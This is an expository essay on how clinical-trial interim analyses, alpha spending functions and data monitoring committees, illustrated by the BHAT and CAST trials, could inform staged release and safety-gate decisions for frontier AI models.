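# Clinical trial interim analysis, alpha spending and data monitoring committees as models for AI release

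## How drug trials and AI releases are decided

A clinical trial is an experiment on people in which researchers give some participants a treatment, give others something else, and compare what happens. Large trials can run for years, and results build up long before the planned end. Someone has to look at them along the way, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients a drug that early results show to be harmful. But every extra look is another chance to mistake luck for an effect, and a company that sees early results may be tempted to change the trial to suit them. Over several decades, statisticians and physicians worked out rules for when to look, how strong the evidence must be, who may see it and who can stop the trial.

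Companies that build artificial intelligence make similar decisions. A developer tests a new system, releases it to some people, monitors its use, and decides whether to give more people access. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a 2023 congressional hearing at which Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked for a regime like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. They also complain that most such comparisons have been vague metaphors. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, present clinical trials as a field with mature governance of its testing. Borrowing the rules for looking at results early would be a narrower step than copying the whole of drug approval, and whether those rules suit AI releases depends on how the two procedures work.

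### From first dose to approval

The sponsor of a new drug, the company or body that runs and pays for its trials, tests it on animals and then on people, in phases. In phase I, as Carpenter and Ezell describe it, researchers check for basic toxicity in people without the disease. In phases II and III they study safety and efficacy in people who have it, and phase III usually includes the large comparison on which approval depends. The sponsor then sends a massive dossier to the regulator, which decides whether the drug may go on sale. After approval, the regulator can order further trials (phase IV), change the label or take the drug off the market. Carpenter and Ezell call this system of compulsory testing tied to a veto "approval regulation". It works partly because everyone knows that the veto applies to a particular molecule.

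Before a trial starts, the sponsor writes a protocol that sets out who may take part, what they will receive and how statisticians will analyse the results. The protocol names a primary endpoint, the main outcome used to judge whether the trial succeeds, such as death within a year. The trial then randomly assigns each participant to the new drug or to a control group, which gets a placebo or the standard treatment. Because of this randomisation, the groups differ only by chance and by the treatment they get, so if chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference in their outcomes, the drug is the likely one. Most large drug trials also use blinding, which means that patients, and usually their doctors, do not know who is getting which treatment. Otherwise a doctor who hopes the drug works might treat or assess the two groups differently.

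Suppose 2,000 patients enter a trial, 1,000 in each group, and within a year 100 die in the control group and 75 in the drug group. The null hypothesis is that the drug makes no difference to the death rate. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. People often misread it as the probability that the drug is useless. Here the p-value is about 0.048 on the standard two-sided test for comparing proportions. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would reject it here. One more death in the drug group would have raised the p-value to about 0.058, above the threshold.

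A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, which in a drug trial usually means declaring a useless drug effective. The type I error rate, or alpha, is the probability of making this error when the null hypothesis is true, and the 0.05 convention sets it at 5%. A type II error is missing a real effect, and power is the probability of detecting one. Power depends heavily on the number of patients. If the drug in the example truly lowers the death rate from 10% to 7.5%, a trial of 2,000 patients has only about an even chance of detecting the effect. Raising the power to 80% takes roughly 4,000 patients.

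All of this assumes a single analysis at the end. An interim analysis, or look, is done on the results so far, before the planned end, and can change what happens next. Testing at the 5% level at each of several looks raises the overall chance of error above 5%, so statisticians use alpha spending to limit the total and divide it among the looks.

In many large trials, interim results are reviewed by a data monitoring committee (DMC), also called a data and safety monitoring board. This group is independent of the sponsor, sees the results by treatment arm and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. Such committees have existed since at least the early 1960s, according to the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed making them formal, arguing that people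 close to a trial may not be fully objective about its early results. The sponsor appoints the committee, which only advises. The FDA recommends one for any controlled trial that compares deaths or serious illness, but its regulations require one only for certain emergency research without patients' consent. For short trials, the FDA suggests building in pauses so that the committee can review the data before the next group of participants enrols.

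### From training run to general access

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. A training run is the long computation that sets them. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer then trains the model to be an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some requests. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during the run, called checkpoints or snapshots.

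Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes enough about its procedure to serve as the example. The fullest account is in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is more than 200 pages long and came out with those models in September. A newer version followed in November, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who reads these cards closely, found no meaningful change in the summary of training.

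A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do harm. Some evaluations measure a failure rate, the share of cases in which the model does something it should not, such as helping with a dangerous request. Others measure a worrying skill, so a higher score is more concerning. Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots during training, then judges the model's risk from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Different tests may use different snapshots. For Mythos 5.1, the experts who tested how useful it could be for biological and chemical weapons generally worked with an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without safeguards, because refusals could have hidden what the model knew. The automated tests on novel weapons ran on the final version.

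A release gate is a test with a pass mark that a version must meet before the developer releases it, or releases it more widely. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of them at Google, want clinical and development teams to set numerical pass marks for each phase of a health product, according to its clinical risk. Anthropic's marks are looser. On two long virology tasks it treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and its Mythos 5.1 model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a DNA design test the mark for "low concern" was success on all ten target pathogens, and the model succeeded on one. Neither result decided the release. Anthropic weighed them with other evidence, treated the model as possibly able to help people with basic training make known weapons, and released it with protections to match that risk. It judged that the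 model fell short of a higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the same judgement about version 5.2 but wanted to know what number would have crossed that threshold.

So people make the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff experts write a risk report every three to six months, and each new model gets a system card. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development and release plans that depend on it may go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Both bodies must approve the decision only when a major part of the case is that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

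Testers from other organisations try versions of a model before launch, and Anthropic takes their findings into account. A risk report must have a full outside review only if it both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits too much from its public version for readers to judge it. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's.

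In a staged release, a developer gives an AI system to successively larger groups of users, deciding before each expansion whether to proceed. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. It released Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but relaxes some of those safeguards, only to vetted users. In September Anthropic had a verification programme for the life sciences and promised one for cybersecurity in the near future. By 9 November organisations could apply through both, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Three weeks later the company paused the last step, general release, for new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

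Changes to an AI system continue after release. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. The safeguards changed too, and those on Fable 5.1 block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues consider such revision essential and want developers to use what they learn from monitoring in the next round of training.

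This makes it harder to say exactly what passed a test. The weights alone do not identify what was tested, since Fable and Mythos share them but respond differently to the same request. Instructions also affect responses. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where it runs under standing safety instructions, than it did without them. The closest equivalent to a drug is therefore a frozen version, a model whose weights, instructions, tools and safeguards stay fixed during testing.

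### The analogy as an argument

With that settled, the parts of the two procedures line up roughly as follows.

| Drug trial | AI release |
|---|---|
| The drug | A frozen version |
| Participants | Exposed people: users, and others whom their use affects |
| Primary endpoint | Failure rate on a defined harmful behaviour |
| Interim analysis | Evaluation before access widens |
| Data monitoring committee | Outside reviewer |
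| Regulator's approval | Wider release |

Trial rules protect early decisions about drugs, and a staged AI release is also a series of early decisions. This similarity justifies using the same rules for a staged release only if AI releases share all six features that make the rules work in trials.

1. Someone counts the looks, and each look adds independent data. In a trial the looks follow a plan, and each brings in outcomes that nobody has analysed before. A developer would need a similar count of its evaluations, with fresh evidence each time.

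2. The rules limit the error that matters. Alpha usually caps the chance of declaring a useless drug effective. For a release, the error to fear is false clearance: passing a version that does not meet the safety standard.

3. People who can change the product do not see the interim results. The FDA's worry is that trial organisers who know how the comparison is going cannot help being influenced when they decide whether to alter the trial. The AI counterpart would be a training team that does not see the results of the evaluations between stages.

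4. An independent body can get a stop heeded. A DMC has only the power to recommend, so what counts is whether the sponsor acts on the advice.

5. Exposure grows in steps that someone can halt. Patients join a trial gradually, and closing enrolment spares everyone who has not yet joined. A developer would have to widen access in the same gradual way and be able to stop.

6. The product is the same at every look. Patients who enter a trial in its third year get the same molecule as those who entered in the first, so all the data bear on one question. AI developers often retrain a model between one evaluation and the next.

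Part of the argument can fail while the rest holds, because its premises support different conclusions. Calculating the chance of a wrong decision over the whole sequence of looks requires a count of the looks, the right choice of which error to control, and a product that doesn't change. Confidentiality and independence protect the judgement of the people involved, and gradual exposure limits how many people a mistake can affect. A developer that could not offer a trial's 5% error guarantee might therefore still have good reason to want a data monitoring committee.

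## Repeated looks, stopping boundaries and alpha spending

Suppose a drug does nothing, and a committee tests for a difference at the 5% level at every look and ends the trial as soon as it finds one. A lucky streak that would have faded by the planned end can then produce a false positive, because the committee stopped the trial while the streak lasted.

For equally spaced looks at outcomes that follow a bell curve, the total type I error rate grows as follows.

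| Looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

Klim McPherson's two-page note of 1974 showed that ten looks at the data push the error rate to nearly 20%, and that testing at the 1.07% level each time brings it back to 5%. He had published similar calculations with the statistician Peter Armitage in 1969. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits the note with making the problem clear to doctors.

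Repeated looks inflate the error rate less when outcomes are yes-or-no and the sample is small. For matched pairs, *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives a true error rate of 5.5% at ten pairs and 23% at a hundred. A handful of yes-or-no results can rarely reach significance, so the earliest looks add little risk.

### Why the looks overlap

The usual test statistic, Z, is the observed difference divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance. A Z beyond 1.96 in either direction corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. At each look the committee calculates Z from all the results so far. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, write the statistic at look k, when equal batches of patients arrive between looks, as

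Z(k) = [Z\*(1) + Z\*(2) + … + Z\*(k)] / √k

where Z\*(k) is the statistic from the kth batch alone. If the drug does nothing, each batch's statistic is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

The second look reuses the first batch, so Z(1) and Z(2) have a correlation of √(1/2), or about 0.71. The correlation between look j and a later look k is √(j/k), which is 0.89 for the fourth and fifth looks. The running total in the brackets changes between looks only by the new batch's statistic, which is independent of everything before it. This property, called independent increments, makes it possible to calculate the error rate. A computer starts with the distribution of running totals among trials that are still going, adds the next batch, calculates the share that crosses the stopping boundary, removes those trials and repeats.

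Two looks give a false positive rate of 8.3% rather than 10% because about a third of the trials that are falsely significant at the first look would still be significant at the second if they continued. Simply adding the rates for the two looks counts those trials twice.

If a trial measures five unrelated outcomes and tests each once at 5%, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, compared with 14% for five looks at one outcome. The standard correction for multiple outcomes, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by five and tests each outcome at 1%. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* points out that this is stricter than repeated looks require, because the looks share data. With five looks, a threshold of 1.58% at each is enough to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

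The difference between using several tests and repeating one test is greater for a release gate. Suppose a developer requires a version to pass five safety tests, each with at most a 5% chance of passing a version that has the fault it tests for. Adding tests doesn't raise the chance of false clearance, because an unsafe version must still pass the test for its particular fault. But if the developer runs one test at five different times and releases the version after any pass, an unsafe version has five chances to pass, and its overall chance of false clearance can exceed 5%.

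### Three boundaries

A stopping boundary deals with the inflation by raising the threshold at some or all of the looks. The three classical boundaries, all from the 1970s, differ in how they spread the extra strictness across the looks. The table gives the critical value of Z for five equally spaced looks at a total two-sided alpha of 5%, with the matching p-value in brackets.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
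|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 4.56 (0.000005) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 2 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 3.23 (0.0013) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 3 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.63 (0.0085) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 4 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.28 (0.0228) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 5 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.04 (0.0417) | 1.96 (0.05) |

Pocock's boundary uses the same critical value at every analysis. This makes it fairly easy to stop early but harder to succeed at the final analysis. A final Z of 2.2 (p = 0.028) would be a success in a trial with a single analysis but fails under Pocock's rule, which many clinicians find hard to accept, according to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*. The trial also needs more patients to keep its power. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 90% power, a trial with one analysis needs 168 patients, while a Pocock design needs up to 200 with five looks and up to 220 with ten.

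O'Brien and Fleming's critical value for Z at look k of K is a constant times √(K/k). For five looks the constant is 2.04. Multiplying both sides by √k turns Z back into the running total, which must reach 4.56 at every look. One batch almost never reaches that total by chance, so stopping at the first look is nearly impossible. The threshold at the last look is 2.04, close to the ordinary 1.96.

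According to the chapter's calculations, an O'Brien-Fleming trial with three looks and 90% power has a maximum sample size 1.6% larger than a trial with no interim analysis. For a Pocock trial, the increase is 15%. But if the drug works as well as the planners hoped, the Pocock trial ends sooner on average, after 72% of the single-analysis sample, compared with 80% for O'Brien-Fleming. So a sponsor who badly wants an early answer has some reason to choose Pocock.

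The Haybittle-Peto rule, the crudest, sets one very strict threshold for all the interim looks and then tests at the usual 5% at the end. DeMets and Lan illustrate it with an interim critical value of 3.5; others use a p-value of 0.001, as in the table. The total error rate slightly exceeds 5%. To guarantee that it doesn't, a statistician can subtract the interim thresholds from the final one, which for four interim looks at 0.001 leaves 0.05 − 4 × 0.001 = 0.046.

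None of these boundaries corrects the estimate of how well the drug works. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to stop when the observed effect happens to be high, so their estimates are too large. In the chapter's simulation of trials with ten Pocock looks and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations, the average estimate among trials that reached significance was 0.53. Penn State's *Alpha Spending Function approach* notes that the bias is larger the earlier a trial stops. For the same reason, an AI version that cleared a safety test early would tend to look safer than it is.

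### Spending alpha as information arrives

The rules of Pocock and of O'Brien and Fleming require the number of looks to be set in advance and assume equal amounts of data between looks. In practice, committees meet when their members are free, patients enrol slowly, and an alarming result sometimes calls for an extra meeting. Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, removed both requirements. Their method sets in advance how fast the trial may use up its alpha, and calculates each threshold only when the look happens.

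Trial statisticians measure progress by the information fraction, t, which is the share of the planned statistical information collected so far. When a trial compares averages, t is the number of patients measured divided by the target number. When it compares survival, t is roughly the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end, because patients who are still alive add little information about a difference in death rates. An alpha spending function α(t) gives the total type I error the trial may have used by fraction t. It starts at 0 when t = 0, never falls, and reaches the full alpha when t = 1.

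The most widely known spending function comes from applying the O'Brien-Fleming rule to continuously monitored data. The running total, rescaled so that the trial ends at t = 1, is B(t) = √t × Z(t). If the drug has no effect, B(t) follows Brownian motion, a random path that starts at 0. Its change over any interval has mean 0 and variance equal to the interval's length, and is independent of its past. On this scale, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary is a horizontal line at some height b.

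Once the path touches the line, it is as likely to be above it as below it at any later time, because its future steps are symmetric. So half of the paths that touch b before time t are above b at time t. Turning this round, the chance of having touched b by time t is twice the chance of being above b at time t:

P(touched b by t) = 2 × P(B(t) > b) = 2 − 2Φ(b/√t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, this probability must equal alpha at t = 1. That happens when b is z, the critical value of an ordinary two-sided test at the same alpha. The O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function is therefore

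α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

For a one-sided test at 5%, z is 1.645. A two-sided test at 5% splits the alpha into 2.5% in each direction, so z is 1.96 on each side. Using 1.645 on both sides would allow a total error of 10%.

Pocock's boundary has no equivalent derivation. A constant threshold for Z, watched continuously from the very start, is certain to be crossed at some point however high it is, a consequence of a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm. Lan and DeMets instead chose a simple formula whose thresholds come out close to Pocock's:

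α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

The logarithm is 0 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1, so the cumulative alpha spent rises from zero at the start of the trial to the full alpha at the end. The next table shows what the two functions allow for five equally spaced looks and a two-sided alpha of 5%.

| Information fraction | O'Brien-Fleming type: alpha used so far | Critical value | Pocock type: alpha used so far | Critical value |
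|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000001 | 4.88 | 0.0148 | 2.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.0008 | 3.36 | 0.0262 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.0076 | 2.68 | 0.0354 | 2.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.0244 | 2.29 | 0.0432 | 2.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.0500 | 2.03 | 0.0500 | 2.39 |

To get from spending to thresholds, the statistician works forwards one look at a time. At the first look, the critical value c₁ is the one that a useless drug would exceed with probability α(t₁). The second, c₂, must satisfy

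P(|Z(1)| < c₁ and |Z(2)| ≥ c₂) = α(t₂) − α(t₁)

The left side is the chance of a first false positive at the second look. Calculating it requires the correlation between the two statistics, which is √(t₁/t₂). Thresholds for later looks are calculated the same way, with more numerical integration. Each threshold depends only on the looks up to that point, so the statistician doesn't need to know how many will follow.

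*A gentle introduction to group sequential design* describes a depression drug trial whose interim analysis came earlier than planned. The trial had a one-sided alpha of 10%. The planners expected the analysis at half the information, 67 of 134 patients, but it took place at 59 patients, or 44%. The spending function allowed 0.020 of alpha at the planned time but only 0.013 at the actual one. This raised the critical value from 2.05 to 2.22, so the drug needed a stronger result to justify stopping.

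An added look takes its alpha from the looks after it. Suppose a committee using the O'Brien-Fleming-type function in the table adds a meeting at t = 0.5, between its meetings at 0.4 and 0.6. By then the function allows 0.0031 in total, so the extra look may use the 0.0023 not yet spent. That leaves 0.0046 for the look at 0.6, instead of 0.0068. The total stays at 5%. If the committee skips a look, that look's alpha passes to the next one. *Spending functions*, a chapter on trial-design software, gives an example in which a committee skips its fourth look and holds its last slightly early, and the final critical value falls from 2.03 to 2.01.

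This flexibility holds only if the committee does not choose its look times based on the results. The calculation allots alpha to each look by averaging over everything that could have happened earlier, including unremarkable results. A committee that has seen the last result can use it to pick a favourable date. If Z is just under the boundary, the committee can meet again next month, while Z is likely to still be high. If Z is low, it can wait and give Z time to rise. Choosing dates this way makes the chance of crossing the boundary higher than the spending function allows.

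In practice the damage is usually small. DeMets and Lan report that with either of the two functions above, more than doubling the frequency of looks after a strong trend has very little effect on the total alpha. They also describe a worst-case study by Proschan and colleagues, which found that someone trying as hard as possible to abuse a spending function could double the error rate. With the most common functions, though, even deliberate abuse raised the error rate no more than could reasonably happen by accident. Doubling the error rate is bad, but the result is still much lower than the error rate from a hundred uncorrected looks.

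These methods took time to gain acceptance. Gluud and Thorlund describe two decades of argument over the best way to spend alpha, and say that from 1998 American and European regulators endorsed designs that set the spending in advance. By then several large trials had used the methods, and one of those trials had prompted Lan and DeMets to invent their own.

### The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial

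That trial, usually called BHAT, tested whether propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline on the heart, reduced deaths among people who had recently had a heart attack. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored it. Between 1978 and 1980 researchers randomly assigned 3,837 patients to propranolol or a placebo, and the primary endpoint was death from any cause. Follow-up was due to end in June 1982. Friedman, DeMets and Hardy describe in *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* how the independent monitoring board chose the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which was then so new that the team worked from an unpublished copy of the paper. The board liked that the boundary required stronger evidence to stop early, when there was little data, and kept the final significance threshold close to the usual one.

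The board planned seven looks, about six months apart, and the table shows the six that took place. *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (Reboussin, DeMets and colleagues, 1996) gives the deaths and statistics. The boundary follows from O'Brien and Fleming's formula for seven looks.

| Look | Deaths so far | Observed Z | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1979 | 56 | 1.68 | 5.46 |
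| October 1979 | 77 | 2.24 | 3.86 |
| March 1980 | 126 | 2.37 | 3.15 |
| October 1980 | 177 | 2.30 | 2.73 |
| April 1981 | 247 | 2.34 | 2.44 |
| October 1981 | 318 | 2.82 | 2.23 |

A committee that tested at the 5% level at every look would have stopped the trial in October 1979, based on 77 deaths. Z stayed above 1.96 at every later look, so in hindsight the committee would have been right about the drug. But it would have had much weaker evidence, and using the same rule in other trials would have produced false positives at the rates above.

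The April 1981 look was the most difficult. Z was just short of the boundary, and that month another team had published a trial of a similar drug, timolol, in which deaths fell from 16.2% to 10.4%. The board still recommended continuing the trial. Earlier trials of such drugs had given conflicting results, and nobody knew the long-term effects. All BHAT patients were at least six months past their heart attack, and there was no evidence that starting treatment so late helped, so leaving the placebo group untreated did not seem unethical. The board also advised telling the investigators about timolol.

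In October Z passed the boundary comfortably. The board also considered conditional power, the chance that the result would still be significant at the planned end of the trial. Under the most likely forecast of future deaths, and assuming propranolol had no further effect, that chance was high enough that a rule of stopping on this basis would have raised the type I error rate only from 5% to at most 5.5%. Nine more months would have added little precision to the estimates for the first two years. The patients had also been promised in their consent form that the study would stop as soon as the drug proved beneficial.

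Some board members wanted to continue because doctors would prescribe propranolol for many years, and hardly any patient had yet reached four years in the trial. They also worried that a trial that ended early might persuade fewer doctors. The board recommended stopping in a closely divided vote, and the institute agreed. After an average of 25 months, 9.8% of the placebo group had died, compared with 7.2% of the propranolol group.

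Critics later pointed out that the trial had not met the boundary's assumptions. The formula assumes equal amounts of new information between looks, but the board met by the calendar, and the number of new deaths between looks ranged from 21 to 71. DeMets and Lan say that simulations found the effect of this unequal spacing to be small for this boundary. But nobody could say what the threshold should have been if the board had called an extra meeting, and that problem led to the spending function.

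Reboussin and colleagues reanalyzed BHAT with a function that spends alpha linearly, α(t) = αt. If t is the share of the planned 48 months, the critical value is 2.43 in April 1981 and 2.38 in October. If t is the share of the 628 deaths that the designers expected, the values are 2.61 and 2.54. Either way, the trial first crosses its boundary at the sixth look.

The agreement depends on the choice of function and on the expected total number of deaths. Before the trial began, BHAT's designers expected 628 deaths, but patients died less often than they had assumed, and a later estimate put the total by June 1982 at around 400. With a total of 628, the 318 deaths in October 1981 are 51% of the information, and the O'Brien-Fleming-type function allows a total alpha of 0.0033. The trial's Z of 2.82 has a p-value of 0.0048, so it would not have crossed the boundary. With a total of 400, the same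 deaths are 80% of the information, the function allows 0.024, and the trial crosses easily. For a sponsor that spends alpha by information, the planned total therefore matters as much as the count so far.

BHAT also shows that a good committee doesn't follow its boundary rigidly. A committee can continue a trial after the results cross the boundary without raising the type I error rate, since it is only being stricter than the rule. It can also stop a trial before the results cross the boundary, because of side effects or news from outside the trial, but then the sponsor can't claim a significant benefit. DeMets and Lan therefore describe boundaries as guidelines and expect the committee to weigh everything else it knows.

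### A frozen AI version checked five times

These methods are easiest to apply to AI when a single frozen version is in limited release. Suppose the developer requires fewer than one harmful response per 1,000 risky requests. Graders will check the responses to 50,000 such requests, drawn at random from real use. The developer will look at the results after every 10,000 and may clear the version for wider access at any look. The null hypothesis is that the version fails the standard, so a type I error means clearing a version that fails. The developer wants the probability of this error to be at most 5%.

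A version exactly at the limit would produce about 10 failures in each batch. The number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected count. If the developer tested at 5% at every look, it would clear the version after 4 or fewer failures in the first batch, 12 or fewer in the first two, and so on. Lan and DeMets give critical values for a one-sided 5% test with O'Brien-Fleming-type spending: 4.23, 2.89, 2.30, 1.96 and 1.74. The comparison below converts both rules into numbers of failures.

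| Requests graded | Failures expected at the limit | Most failures allowed, testing at 5% each time | Most failures allowed, with alpha spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 | No clearance possible |
| 20,000 | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| 30,000 | 30 | 20 | 17 |
| 40,000 | 40 | 29 | 27 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 38 | 37 |

Testing at 5% at every look would clear a version whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit about one time in ten. Alpha spending keeps that chance below 5%, and at the last look it allows only one fewer failure. It is much stricter early on, when even a version that answered all 10,000 risky requests in the first batch without a mistake would not clear. A developer who wants an easier early test could choose a Pocock-type function, but the final look would then be stricter, and the developer would have to choose before seeing the data. Even without that change, a version whose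 true failure rate is half the limit has about a 22% chance of clearing at the second look and about a 75% chance of having cleared by the third.

So the arithmetic is easy to apply to AI release. But the analogy's first premise, that someone counts the looks and each look adds independent data, is harder to meet than it sounds.

Independence fails most obviously if the developer runs the same test questions at every look. A frozen version will give much the same answers each time, so the second run adds almost no information, however many responses the graders mark. Treating those responses as new would make the evidence appear twice as strong as it is, so the developer needs new questions or new users at each look.

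In real use, requests come in clusters, which creates a subtler version of the problem. One user may send hundreds of similar requests, and a trick for getting round the safeguards can spread through a forum in an afternoon. Statisticians allow for clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per user and ρ is the correlation between results from the same user. With 10 requests per user and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the 50,000 requests give about as much information as 18,000 independent ones.

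Many trials face this difficulty too, because they measure each patient several times. DeMets and Lan explain that alpha spending still works if the statistician defines information as one over the variance of the estimate, so that repeated measurements of one patient count for less than measurements of different patients. A trick that spreads between users is harder to account for, because it makes their results related when the formula treats them as independent. The developer could group results by attack method as well as by user, but only for methods it has recognised.

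The outcome also has to mean the same thing at every look. If graders become stricter after the second look, or the developer starts sampling a different kind of request, the later batches measure a different failure rate from the earlier ones. BHAT's outcome was death, which needs little interpretation. Whether an answer about a virus is harmful is much more open to argument, so the plan should include the grading rules as well as the spending function.

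A trial's monitoring board receives results in a report every few months, but staff at a software company may check the failure rate on a live dashboard every morning. Each of those checks counts as a look if a good enough number would have led someone to widen access, even if nobody called it an evaluation. Five official reviews and a hundred such informal checks count as 105 looks. A check that can lead only to a halt need not be counted, because it gives an unsafe version no extra chance of clearance.

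The developer therefore needs a log of every look that could have led to wider access, with the date, the number of graded requests and the result. Without it, nobody can calculate the next threshold correctly. Outsiders can also use the log to check whether the look times followed the plan or the results, since a product team has an obvious reason to bring a review forward after a good week. A simple protection is to schedule looks by the number of graded requests, as in the example, so that nobody chooses when they happen.

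The developer must also stop at the planned total of 50,000 requests. In BHAT, a wrong forecast of deaths changed the information fraction. A developer can fix its total more easily because it chooses how many requests to grade. If the version fails to meet the threshold at 50,000 and the developer grades another 10,000, the developer has given it a sixth chance to pass after spending all the alpha.

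Online services have no natural end date. Software companies already face this problem in A/B tests, in which they randomly show users different versions of a product. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) applies repeated testing to A/B tests with no time limit. It shows that the required significance level cannot stay constant in such a test, though it can come arbitrarily close to constant. A developer that wants to monitor a frozen version indefinitely must therefore make its thresholds stricter over time, or use a measure such as the e-value, whose guarantee can hold however often the developer checks the results.

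## Which error a stopping rule limits

Alpha spending limits the chance of concluding from a trial that a useless drug works. But committees also stop trials because a drug seems to be doing harm or because the trial is unlikely to succeed, and mistakes in those decisions have different consequences. A release gate is meant to prevent harm, so a developer who borrows a stopping rule needs to know which error the rule limits.

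### Benefit, harm and futility

The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of its 2006 guidance, sets a different standard for each reason to stop a trial. To stop for benefit, a committee needs compelling data and an acceptably low risk of a false positive. To stop for harm, it needs a credible increase in the risk of a serious adverse outcome. It stops for futility when the trial is highly unlikely to succeed if it continues. The risk then is a false negative, giving up on a drug that works.

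The FDA thinks stopping a trial for harm should usually require less proof than stopping it for benefit. The sponsor must show that a drug works before it can be sold, so nobody has to prove it dangerous to keep it off the market. Once a drug looks more likely to hurt than to help, enrolling more volunteers to strengthen the proof of harm puts them at risk for little gain. Stopping for harm by mistake may deprive future patients of a useful drug, but it can't put a useless one on sale, so it uses up no alpha.

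A lower bar means more false alarms, since repeated looks for harm can mislead a committee just as repeated looks for benefit can. An unsure committee can recommend something milder than stopping, such as a lower dose, tighter entry criteria or a new warning to participants. The FDA also makes an exception for a drug that seems to be working but may have a serious side effect. Doctors will need to weigh the benefit against the side effect, so the trial may be worth continuing until the side effect is measured more precisely.

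### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are about four times as likely to die as people without them. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and many doctors in the 1980s prescribed them believing that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief by comparing these drugs and a third, moricizine, with a placebo.

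*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes how the trial's monitoring board changed the statistical plan before the first patient enrolled. The investigators had planned to test only for benefit, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The board tightened this to 2.5%, the level used in each direction of a two-sided 5% test, and added an equally strict boundary for harm. It called the harm boundary advisory because it wanted to be free to act before the results crossed it.

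In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the groups labelled only X and Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. These were about 5% of the deaths the trial expected, and the board decided not to find out which group was which. In hindsight, the figures had already crossed the harm boundary. But some deaths had not yet reached the database. Including them would have made the count 10 against 22, which did not cross the boundary, so if the board had stopped the trial that day, its evidence would have weakened as the missing reports came in.

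By the end of March 1989 the difference was much clearer. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a matching placebo (3.0%). In April the board recommended dropping both drugs, when only 15% of the expected events had occurred.

The trial of moricizine continued with a new design that added a placebo group in the first two weeks of treatment. In April 1991 the board saw 12 sudden deaths on moricizine in those two weeks and 3 on placebo, and decided to wait three months. By July the count was 15 to 3, and the chance that the main trial would show a benefit had fallen below 10%. The board stopped the trial for both reasons together.

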